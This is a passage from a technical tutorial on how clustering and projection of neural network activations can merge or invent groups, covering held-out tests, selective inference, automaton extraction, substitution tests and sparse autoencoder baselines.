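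Pires and Branco show how badly an analysis can go wrong without this comparison. They ran five outlier detectors on the tissue samples, and one of them, ROBPCA, flagged ten of the 40 tumour samples. They then simulated 500 datasets from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances. ROBPCA flagged a median of 12 samples in these, when its nominal error rate of 2.5% implies about one. The ten flagged samples in the real data were therefore no evidence of anything unusual.

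The simulation has to include the search for a direction as well as the final test. If we try several directions, we also need a stricter threshold. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* tests each of *d* columns at an error rate of α/(*nd*) instead of α, where *n* is the number of points. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below α/*n*.

### When the held-out values have only one peak

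A negative result might mean that the activations form one cluster or that the search picked the wrong direction. In the earlier three-axis example, k-means with two clusters would cut the data across the widest axis, where the groups coincide. The held-out values would show one peak, even though the groups are six standard deviations apart on another axis.

Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, analyse a search that looks for the direction with the lowest excess kurtosis. This measure of shape is 0 for a Gaussian and negative for two equal groups. It reaches its minimum of −2 when the values form two equal spikes. Two equal Gaussian groups with a separation of *D* have an excess kurtosis of

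−2 × [(*D*²/4)/(1 + *D*²/4)]²

which is −1.14 for *D* = 3.5 and −1.62 for *D* = 6.

Grozavescu and Girolami prove that if *n* is even and the data contain at least *n* − 1 dimensions of pure Gaussian noise, some direction in the noise reaches −2 exactly. With 500 activations and thousands of noisy dimensions, the search would therefore pick a meaningless direction over a real separation of six standard deviations. As they point out, sample splitting would expose this failure but not repair it, since held-out points would show that the direction is useless without leading us to the right one.

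The remedy is to search fewer dimensions or collect more activations. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) cites a result that, under mild conditions, all low-dimensional projections look Gaussian when the points vastly outnumber the dimensions. When the two numbers are comparable, even pure Gaussian noise has projections that don't look Gaussian, although they can depart from it only to a limited extent.

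In Grozavescu and Girolami's experiments, the number of dimensions mattered more than their theory predicted. Based on the trend they measured, searching 32 dimensions instead of two requires a signal about 2.5 times as strong, whereas the theory predicts 1.4 times. They caution that their data don't establish the exact form of this relationship.

Their method of reducing the search relies on a known physical model that specifies which directions can carry a signal. We seldom have such a model for a network, so we usually choose the directions with PCA. This works if the components we keep capture the distinction between the groups, but PCA can drop it in favor of a direction that has more variance and is unrelated to the groups. Keeping 30 components for 5,000 activations is a reasonable compromise, since it includes far more dimensions than a plot shows and leaves many points per dimension.

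Rescaling all directions to the same variance can help reveal thin clusters, but only after this reduction. Pires and Branco prove that rescaling *n* points in at least *n* − 1 dimensions puts every pair the same distance apart, √(2(*n* − 1)). For 500 activations, every distance would be 31.6, and no clustering algorithm could recover the groups from those distances.

### Testing for a difference after clustering

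Clustering the activations and then testing whether the clusters have different means is simpler but unreliable, because clustering separates points into groups with different means even when they all come from one distribution. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points from a single Gaussian, divided each into three clusters, and applied an ordinary test to two of the clusters. The test rejected the hypothesis of equal means far too often.

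Holding out data doesn't help if we then assign the held-out points to clusters by position. Gao and colleagues clustered half the data, assigned each point in the other half to a cluster by its three nearest neighbours, and compared the means of these new groups. The false alarms persisted because this assignment sorts the new points by position too, so the group means are bound to differ.

Suppose the training half leads us to cut a single Gaussian cluster through the middle. If we cut 200 new points at the same place, each side will have about 100 points, and the two means will be 1.6 standard deviations apart. In an ordinary test, this difference would be about 11 standard errors, although there is only one cluster. The dip test would usually find one peak in the same 200 values, because cutting a cluster doesn't create a gap in it.

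A classifier trained on cluster labels has the same problem. If k-means divides a single cloud in two, a linear classifier can learn the straight boundary between the halves and predict the k-means labels of new points almost perfectly. High held-out accuracy is evidence of two groups only if the labels come from a source other than the activations' positions.

Gao and colleagues' solution is to take the clustering into account when calculating the p-value:

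1. Measure the distance between the means of the two clusters.
2. Slide the clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their means, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Find all the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
4. Among those distances, calculate how probable one at least as large as the observed distance would be if the true means were equal.

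In one example, the observed distance between the clusters was 4, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. An ordinary test would also count distances below 2.8, where the algorithm would have produced different clusters and nobody would have compared these ones. The corrected test gave false alarms at the intended rate.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends this approach to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts it to single columns of the table. All these tests assume Gaussian noise, and Gao and colleagues' version also requires independent points and a known noise level. Overestimating the noise still controls false alarms in large samples but makes real differences harder to detect. Activations from the same text aren't independent, and the noise is hard to estimate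 in thousands of correlated dimensions.

A valid test can also reject equality of means where there is no gap, because the two halves of a continuous gradient have different means. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) therefore applies the dip test to look for a continuum between clusters, but warns that the clustering itself can create several peaks. For instance, comparing only the two ends of a continuous cloud leaves out the middle and creates a gap, so the test should include any clusters that lie between them.

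### Matching the correction to the cause

Once we know which stage lost the distinction, we can choose a correction. Each one can also cause new errors:

| Cause | Correction | Possible new error |
|---|---|---|
| The distinction lies outside the plotted components | Plot more components or use a supervised projection | A supervised projection can separate arbitrary groups |
| The neighbour graph links the groups | Lower the perplexity or the number of neighbours | Large groups break up |
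| The placement mixes groups that the graph separates | Change the starting layout or the method | The new layout mixes or splits other groups |
| The algorithm uses too few clusters | Ask for more, or use a Gaussian mixture | The largest group splits |
| The minimum cluster size exceeds the small group | Reduce the minimum size | Chance clumps become clusters |
| A new group gets a known label | Add an "unknown" label | Unusual members of known groups lose their label |
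| The projection removes information that clustering needs | Cluster in the full space and project only for display | Clustering finds no groups, or too many |

For a PCA plot, we can add one component at a time and repeat the labelled test. If accuracy on recipes and chemistry stays near 54% with three components and jumps to 94% with the fourth, the fourth component accounts for most of the separation and should be one of the plot's axes. If accuracy rises slowly over dozens of components, no ordinary PCA plot will show the groups clearly, and a supervised projection is a better choice.

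Lowering the perplexity helps only if the activations contain enough members of the small group. The F-score described earlier can help in choosing a value, but collecting more examples of a rare group is often safer than setting the perplexity so low that every other group splits into pieces.

Running k-means with more clusters may only divide the largest group further, as in the earlier example with three unequal groups. A Gaussian mixture or density clustering corrects this kind of merge more directly.

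We can use held-out activations from the known groups to set the distance limit beyond which an activation is labeled "unknown", for example so that 99% of the held-out activations fall within it. Among 50,000 activations from known groups, about 500 would then be wrongly labeled "unknown".

Kim and colleagues propose another correction, which sharpens the clusters before projecting them. Their method estimates the density around each point from its nearest neighbours in the full space and moves the point a short way towards the denser region. After several rounds, the groups are tighter, and even projections that usually separate groups poorly can show gaps between them. The settings partly determine how many groups appear, and too many rounds blur the borders, so a gap in the sharpened plot still needs to be tested on the original activations.

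### A radio receiver with and without UMAP

Clustering in the full space is often useful, and a study of a radio receiver shows both its value and its limits. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of DeepRx, a network that recovers transmitted bits from a noisy radio signal, for 40,000 simulated signals. They then looked for clusters with HDBSCAN, using a minimum cluster size of five.

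Tuononen and colleagues clustered the data from one of the last layers with and without first using UMAP to reduce it to five dimensions. With UMAP, HDBSCAN put about 24,000 signals into 1,176 clusters that had no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it put about 19,000 signals into 139 clusters, which the researchers found easier to interpret and which included clusters at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise ratio.

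The researchers suspect a splitting error, in which UMAP broke up a continuous cloud. This is plausible, but they judged the clusters by how well they matched known properties of the signals and did not test each division on held-out data. Some of the 139 clusters may be accidental too.

Their results for an earlier layer are stronger evidence that clustering after UMAP was unreliable. Small changes in the minimum cluster size produced completely different numbers of clusters:

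| Minimum cluster size | Clusters after UMAP to five dimensions | Clusters without UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,014 | 8 |
| 7 | 579 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 236 | 2 |
| 13 | 218 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 |

Even the eight clusters found without UMAP overstate how far the activations divide into separate groups. One cluster contained 33,063 signals, and the other seven contained 52 in total. When the researchers used UMAP only to plot the activations, they saw a continuous shape that followed the signal-to-noise ratio. Traditional receivers also adapt gradually to noise, so one large cluster is probably the right description of this layer. Splitting it further to correct a supposed merge would have made the analysis worse.

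Even without UMAP, Tuononen and colleagues clustered summaries of the activations, which gave the estimated density of each channel's values at ten points. When they ran HDBSCAN on the raw activations, it left every signal unclustered. Clustering in the full space may therefore require some preparation, which can discard distinctions too. Here, the summaries omitted where in the signal each value occurred.

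The study also shows that an "unknown" label can exclude familiar signals as well as unfamiliar ones. The researchers tested their clusters with signals whose echoes were spread over a much longer time than any in the network's training data. The original version of the method placed 15.6% of these signals in an existing cluster, while the refined version placed only two signals in one. But the refined version also accepted fewer familiar test signals, 79.0% instead of 91.8%.

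### Splitting states after a counterexample

The corrections so far rely on labels or on the positions of the activations, but we can also use the model's behaviour. If two activations share a cluster but lead the network to different answers, the cluster is too coarse for explaining what the network does.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built a method on this idea. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, called its state, after each symbol. They tried to describe networks that accept or reject sequences as finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. This required grouping each network's state vectors, and an incorrect merge would give the wrong automaton.

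Suppose a network accepts only sequences with balanced parentheses, and the grouping puts its states after "(" and "((" together. Adding ")" to each sequence gives "()", which is balanced, and "(()", which isn't. If the network accepts "()" and rejects "(()", the two states can't belong to the same group.

The method finds such cases systematically:

1. Start with all the network's states in a single group.
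2. Use a standard learning algorithm, L\*, to propose a small automaton based on the network's answers.
3. Follow the proposed automaton and the grouped states in parallel, and look for a group that corresponds to two different states of the automaton.
4. Take an ending for which those two automaton states give different answers, add it to the sequences that led to the group, and run the network on the results.
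5. If the network disagrees with the automaton, give L\* the sequence as a counterexample. If the network confirms the difference, split the group.

Weiss and colleagues split a group by training a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw a curved boundary around one state vector and others like it. Each of these splits adds only one group. The initial split is coarser and divides the space along several dimensions at once, because starting with too few groups could end the search before the method found the important differences.

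On two networks trained on balanced parentheses, the method extracted automata that handled up to eight levels of nesting and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training sequences. With up to 100 clusters, k-means produced automata that only roughly matched the language up to three levels and accepted some unbalanced sequences. K-means sets its clusters before the extraction begins and cannot correct one that turns out to be too coarse.

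Comparing the network with the automaton also exposed errors in the network. One network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly, but the method found an unbalanced sequence that this network wrongly accepted.

Every split starts from two real inputs that the network treats differently, which is much better evidence than a gap in a plot. But the boundary also divides untested states, and it may put some of them on the wrong side. The support vector machine sometimes fails to separate all the conflicting states in one attempt. The method can also stop too early, and agreement between the automaton and the grouping doesn't prove that either matches the network. For networks with complicated behaviour, the method becomes very slow and produces large automata.

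Applying the idea to a transformer takes more care. A recurrent network's state contains everything it carries forward, so two sequences that produce the same state must lead to the same outputs when followed by the same input. A transformer can also attend to earlier tokens, so two prompts may lead to different answers because of information outside the activation we are studying. To attribute the difference to that activation, we would have to swap it between the prompts and leave everything else unchanged.

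### Testing again after each correction

A correction needs its own held-out test because we chose it after seeing the results of the previous test. Suppose we test 20 settings that all perform at chance (50%), each on its own 200 independent activations. The best setting will score about 57% on average, and the probability that at least one scores two or more standard errors above 50% is more than one in three. Reusing the same 200 activations for every setting makes the results less independent, but the best score still tends to be too high.

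The simplest safeguard is to divide the texts into three sets. We use one to train the classifiers and fit the projection, another to choose among the corrections, and the last to test only the chosen correction. If that test fails and we try another correction, we need new texts for its final test.

We should run the new test on every pair of groups, because a correction can repair one pair and damage another. We should also check whether the correction has split a group. For example, raising the number of clusters may separate recipes from chemistry but also divide the recipes in two. We can then apply the unlabelled procedure to the recipes alone. Two peaks in the held-out values would support keeping the division. If there is only one peak, the division may be a splitting error, and we should rejoin the recipes unless other evidence supports keeping them apart.

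## How far cluster-based interpretations of a model can be trusted

A held-out test can show that a layer separates recipes from chemistry instructions, but later layers may not use the difference. Most researchers who cluster activations want to explain what a model does, so they need to know whether it uses the groups they found. They can check by running the model with simplified activations in place of the real ones.

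### The substitution test

The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record the activation *x* at the layer under study.
2. Replace *x* with the centre of its cluster, which is the average of the full activations in that cluster.
3. Run the remaining layers as usual.
4. Compare the output with the original one.

We can test a PCA plot in the same way by keeping only the plotted components. The replacement is then

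*x̂* = *μ* + *PP*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average activation and the columns of *P* are the directions in the plot. t-SNE has no formula for turning a plotted position back into an activation, so for a t-SNE plot we have to use cluster centres.

The simplest comparison is the share of inputs for which the model's top prediction stays the same. A more sensitive one uses the loss, which is the model's average penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Scaling the increase in loss makes it easier to interpret:

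damage = (*L*_centre − *L*_original) / (*L*_zero − *L*_original)

Here *L*_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. A value of 0 means the substitution did not increase the loss, and 1 means it increased the loss as much as zeroing the activation.

Every cluster centre discards the differences within its cluster, so some damage is normal even when the clusters are right. To isolate the effect of a merge, we can run the test once with the shared centre and once with a separate centre for each suspected group. In this invented example, recipes and chemistry instructions share a cluster:

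| Replacement | Same top prediction, recipes | Same top prediction, chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the shared cluster | 70% | 64% |
| Centre of the activation's own group | 93% | 91% |
| Centre of a random half of the shared cluster | 70% | 64% |

Separate centres restore 23 points of agreement for recipes and 27 for chemistry, so the model uses the distinction between them and the merge affects these outputs. Splitting the cluster into random halves controls for the number of centres, and it doesn't help because each half has almost the same centre as the whole cluster. If the separate centres had done no better than the shared one, the merge would have made no difference to these outputs.

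The centre of a merged cluster may lie between two groups, where real activations never occur. Replacing an activation with that centre could then change the output just because the vector is unlike any the network produces. Using a real activation from the other group instead avoids this, provided the two inputs are otherwise similar.

The test can also miss a distinction that the model uses. If we replace the activation of one token, a transformer may recover the lost information from the other tokens. Replacing the layer's whole output at every token prevents this. A problem that is harder to fix is that the test covers only the inputs we run, and the model may not need the distinction for those inputs.

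### Nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found clear examples of this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket and match its type.

The second attention layer matched the brackets. In an attention layer, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and it draws information from tokens whose keys match its query. Here the vectors encoded how deeply each bracket was nested, so a token could attend to the most recent bracket at its own depth.

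The researchers collected the queries and keys, each a vector of 32 numbers, from 1,000 training sequences. They simplified them by singular value decomposition, keeping only the strongest directions, or by k-means, replacing each vector with the nearest cluster centre. They then ran the model with the simplified vectors and compared its predictions with the original model's.

The simplified model, with only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set, even when the bracket types were different. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The training patterns were all short, so the researchers tested short and long new patterns separately.

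On new patterns, the simplified model tended to attend to a bracket that came too early by an even number of positions. This happened because the simplified vectors kept whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth, so brackets at depths 3 and 5, for example, could become hard to tell apart. Odd or even depth was often enough in short sequences, probably because few brackets are open at once.

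k-means produced the same kind of gap, although its clusters looked easy to interpret. With 16 clusters, the queries were grouped largely by depth, and the nearest cluster of keys usually had the same depth. A reader would conclude that the model matches brackets by depth. That is right in outline, but a model that used only the cluster centres would handle new patterns worse than the real one does.

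The original and simplified models also disagreed on sequences with deeper nesting than the training data. The original model reached about 75% accuracy on these sequences. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons for these gaps. The sample used to find the directions contained no deeper brackets, so the method would miss any direction used only for them. The method also favours strongly represented features over weak ones, as PCA did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. Adding deeper sequences to the sample would help with the missing depths but might not recover a weak feature.

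A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. The researchers replaced the second layer's attention, which spreads over several tokens, with attention to only the best-matching token. The simplified model closely matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate. Someone who described the layer as "attending to the most recent open bracket" would therefore overestimate how well the original model handles deep nesting.

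### Computer code and larger models

The researchers repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predicted the next character of Java code. Each layer had four attention heads, which are separate units that each compute how much weight to give each character in the input. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original model predicted correctly.

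Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not been trained on. It did not clearly differ for Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that brackets in human-written code also depend on other nearby cues, so losing some information about depth does less harm.

The gap was widest for tasks that require precise matching, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. For repeated names, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. This head appeared to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Averaging over all heads and characters would have largely hidden the drop in agreement.

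All these models were small, so the same percentages may not apply to a large language model. Simplifying several components at once might also do more damage than simplifying one. The size of the gap in today's models is still unknown, and it matters for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that finding no mechanism for deception in a simplified version of a model does not show that the model is safe, because the original may compute the same outputs differently.

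The bracket experiment shows why a substitution test should include inputs that differ from those used to find the clusters, especially in ways that make the task harder. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying AI through its training, likewise recommends testing explanations on unfamiliar inputs and checking whether they predict when a model will fail.

### The dispute over the shape of categories

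A merge hides structure that matters, but researchers can also make the opposite mistake and find meaning in a pattern that almost any data would produce. A dispute about how language models represent categories shows how hard it can be to tell whether a pattern is meaningful.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors that a language model uses to score each possible next word. They first whitened the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each concept, such as "animal", from the words that belong to it.

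Park and colleagues reported two patterns. Categories such as mammals, birds and fish formed the corners of a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. The vector for a broad concept, such as "animal", was perpendicular to the difference between it and the vector for a narrower concept, such as "mammal", as if moving from "animal" to "mammal" added detail without changing how much something counted as an animal. They tested this on 957 related concepts in Google's Gemma model.

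*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes that the simplices formed by categories, and the apparent right angles in their plots, reveal anything about the model. It applies the original code to five meaningless categories, each with about 100 random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and finds both patterns again. Animal categories also produce both patterns when random vectors replace the trained word vectors.

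The simplices are the easier result to explain, because the centres of a few categories in a space of 2,048 dimensions will almost always form a simplex. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie on one plane.

Right angles also arise easily in 2,048 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or about 0.02, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. Whitening tends to spread the word vectors out further, and could make them all exactly perpendicular if there were no more words than dimensions.

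Suppose "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we call them a category. Its average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If "toaster" alone is a subcategory, its vector is (1, 0, 0), and the difference between the two is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Multiplying the difference by the category vector gives

2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0

The difference is perpendicular to the category, although the category is nonsense. This happens because "toaster" contributes to both averages.

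Park replied that high dimensions could not explain everything, and a later version of the paper added several baselines. When the researchers paired a concept with a random parent, the cosines were no longer close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors but kept each narrow concept's words inside the broader one, the right angles remained, as in the toaster example, which supported part of the criticism.

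*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes the most informative baseline, which estimates each concept from its own random 70% of the words. The narrow concept's words are then no longer all part of the broader estimate. According to Park, only the real vectors, not the shuffled ones, kept their right angles under this test.

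In the toaster example, if we estimate the category from "penguin" and "cactus" alone, its vector is (0, 1/2, 1/2), and its cosine with the difference becomes about −0.58. Real animal words share a common part, which appears in the estimates for both "animal" and "mammal" and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference can therefore stay nearly perpendicular to "animal" even when the estimates use different words.

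Park also objected to a plot in which "sadness" and "joy" seemed perpendicular, because the plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. With that vector, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle. The critics had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but Park argued that they needn't, since some contexts make both words more likely.

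On balance, the right angles survive the best control, but the simplices provide little information. Surviving the control doesn't show that the right angles have a function, because Nava and Wyart show that they can come from word statistics alone. They found that how often words appear near each other falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Vectors built from the fitted curve had nearly the same right angles as Gemma's, and shuffling the parents did not reproduce this match.

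Their theory also predicts which groups a PCA plot will merge. In a family tree of organisms, the first component has the same sign for every word, the second separates plants from animals, and only the third and fourth separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. A plot of the first two components would therefore put birds and fish together, although the full vectors distinguish them. Nava and Wyart found this order in both Gemma and simple word vectors, and concluded that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism dedicated to hierarchies. The geometry could still be useful to the model, but only an intervention could establish that.

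### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A randomly initialised network is another useful baseline, because it has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this baseline to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands of learned ones. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to a concept.

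The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature from examples that activated it, and the researchers scored how well the description identified further examples. For many of the models, the scores were similar with trained and random weights, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

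A random network still gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to single words and are easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, while features in the random models did not become more complex with depth. The usual interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

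In a substitution test, Heap and colleagues also replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the loss. They note that this test makes sense only for the trained model. A random network predicts so badly that replacing its activations hardly changes the loss. The test measures whether the features retain the information a working model needs, which high interpretability scores do not show.

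Even good results on functional tests can be misleading, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found. They kept the language models intact and restricted the autoencoders instead, fixing some of their weights at random values or keeping them close to where they started. The best restricted versions scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders:

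| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts in the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An autoencoder with thousands of directions can do well on these tests without having the right ones, so a good score is weak evidence that any particular feature is real. Trained autoencoders may still find something real.

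Researchers tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore miss rare features even when its overall fit looks good, much as PCA can miss rare clusters.

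### Clusters that make sense to readers

Some clusters look convincing. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 Small, HDBSCAN grouped autoencoder features by the similarity of their directions. One cluster contained 17 features for words such as "northern" and "southern", and another contained features for the days of the week and "yesterday". The algorithm used only the directions, so such consistent themes are unlikely to be due to chance.

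Most features didn't join any cluster, however. HDBSCAN grouped at most about 35% of them in any layer of GPT-2 Small, and less than 10% in every layer of the larger Gemma-2-2B. People also chose the clusters they examined most closely because those clusters were interesting, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

A cluster can have a clear theme and still contain a merge. One cluster joined five features for different uses of the word "side". They form a single group by word, but if the model continues a sentence differently after "the side of the road" than after "a side effect", they may form two or more groups by their effects on its output. Nobody ran a substitution test on these clusters to check.

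k-means can also approximate activations surprisingly well. In another informal experiment, it divided activations of 512 numbers from Pythia-70M into about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters. Replacing each activation with its cluster centre preserved 72% to 87% of the variance, comparable to some basic sparse autoencoders but worse than better ones.

This result is some evidence of structure in the activations. If they varied equally in all 512 directions, like round Gaussian noise, 16,000 centres could explain only about 4% of the variance of new points. But the structure need not consist of separate groups. With 16 clusters, k-means explains about 99% of the variance of a single bell-shaped group of points along one line, so a few dominant directions could account for much of the result. A fairer comparison would use simulated activations with the same covariance as the real ones.

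A high share of explained variance doesn't rule out merges either. Suppose two groups each make up 0.5% of the activations, and the squared distance between their centres equals the total variance. By the formula for joining clusters given earlier, merging them lowers the explained variance by only 0.25 percentage points, say from 80% to 79.75%. If one group leads the model to answer a question and the other leads it to refuse, the merge could hide the distinction the researcher most wanted to find.

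The name given to a cluster also needs testing. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) averaged a model's activations over questions to which it gave the same answer, such as "Argentina", and used the nearest average to identify its answers to other questions. Late in the network, this worked for 86% to 94% of test questions. Averages based on the correct answers identified the correct answer for only 61% to 75%. "What the model will answer" is therefore a better name for these groups than "the correct answer". The tests couldn't show whether an average represented more than preparation to output a particular word.

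### What a paper should report

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) is a good example of how to report a cluster analysis. The researchers clustered sentences from a model's written reasoning to see what changes when it commits to an action. They report reducing 2,880 dimensions to 100, which kept 77.84% of the variance, and using k-means with 12 clusters. They also report that HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences ungrouped. They compared each sentence in which the model committed to an action with one at a similar position in the same decision, so that ordinary progress through the reasoning could not explain the difference. They numbered the clusters instead of giving them names that the evidence might not support.

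Results should also cover more than one setting. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) tests whether related emotions tend to fall into the same clusters, while varying the layer, the number of clusters, the random start and the algorithm. In some of these checks, the effect was positive in 35% to 93% of configurations, depending on the model, and statistically significant in 10% to 80%. The researchers therefore limit their claim to their main k-means procedure. Readers could not have seen this variation if the paper had reported only one favourable configuration.

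A report of a cluster analysis should also describe small preparation steps. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between k-means centres in Pythia-160m. Subtracting the average activation from every vector reduced it to 0.002. The centres had seemed alike mainly because every activation shared the same offset, which could easily be mistaken for a relationship between clusters.

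Before accepting a claim that a model has certain groups, a reader should be able to find the following:

| What to report | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| The model, layer and token positions, and the number of independent texts | Rare groups with too few examples; repeated inputs that look like a group |
| Centring, scaling, the dimensions kept and their share of the variance | Distinctions lost before clustering; similarity caused by a shared offset |
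| The projection and clustering settings, and how the researchers chose them | Merges caused by the settings; plots selected for their appearance |
| The share of points left without a cluster | Claims that cover only a small part of the data |
| Results for other layers, numbers of clusters, random starts and algorithms | Groups that depend on one choice |
| Held-out separation in the full space for each pair of groups | Merges hidden by an overall average |
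| The same analysis on shuffled labels, simulated data and a randomly initialised network | Patterns that would appear without any learning |
| Random examples from each cluster, including ones that don't fit its name | Mixed clusters with a misleading label |
| Substitution results with shared and separate centres, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Merges that change what the model does |

Stronger claims need more evidence. A plot that only illustrates a result measured in the full space needs little more than a report of its settings. A claim that a layer distinguishes two groups needs the held-out test, and a claim that the model relies on them needs the substitution test as well. Before claiming that a model has no group of a certain kind, such as a separate state for deceptive answers, researchers should show that their method can find a known group of that size.
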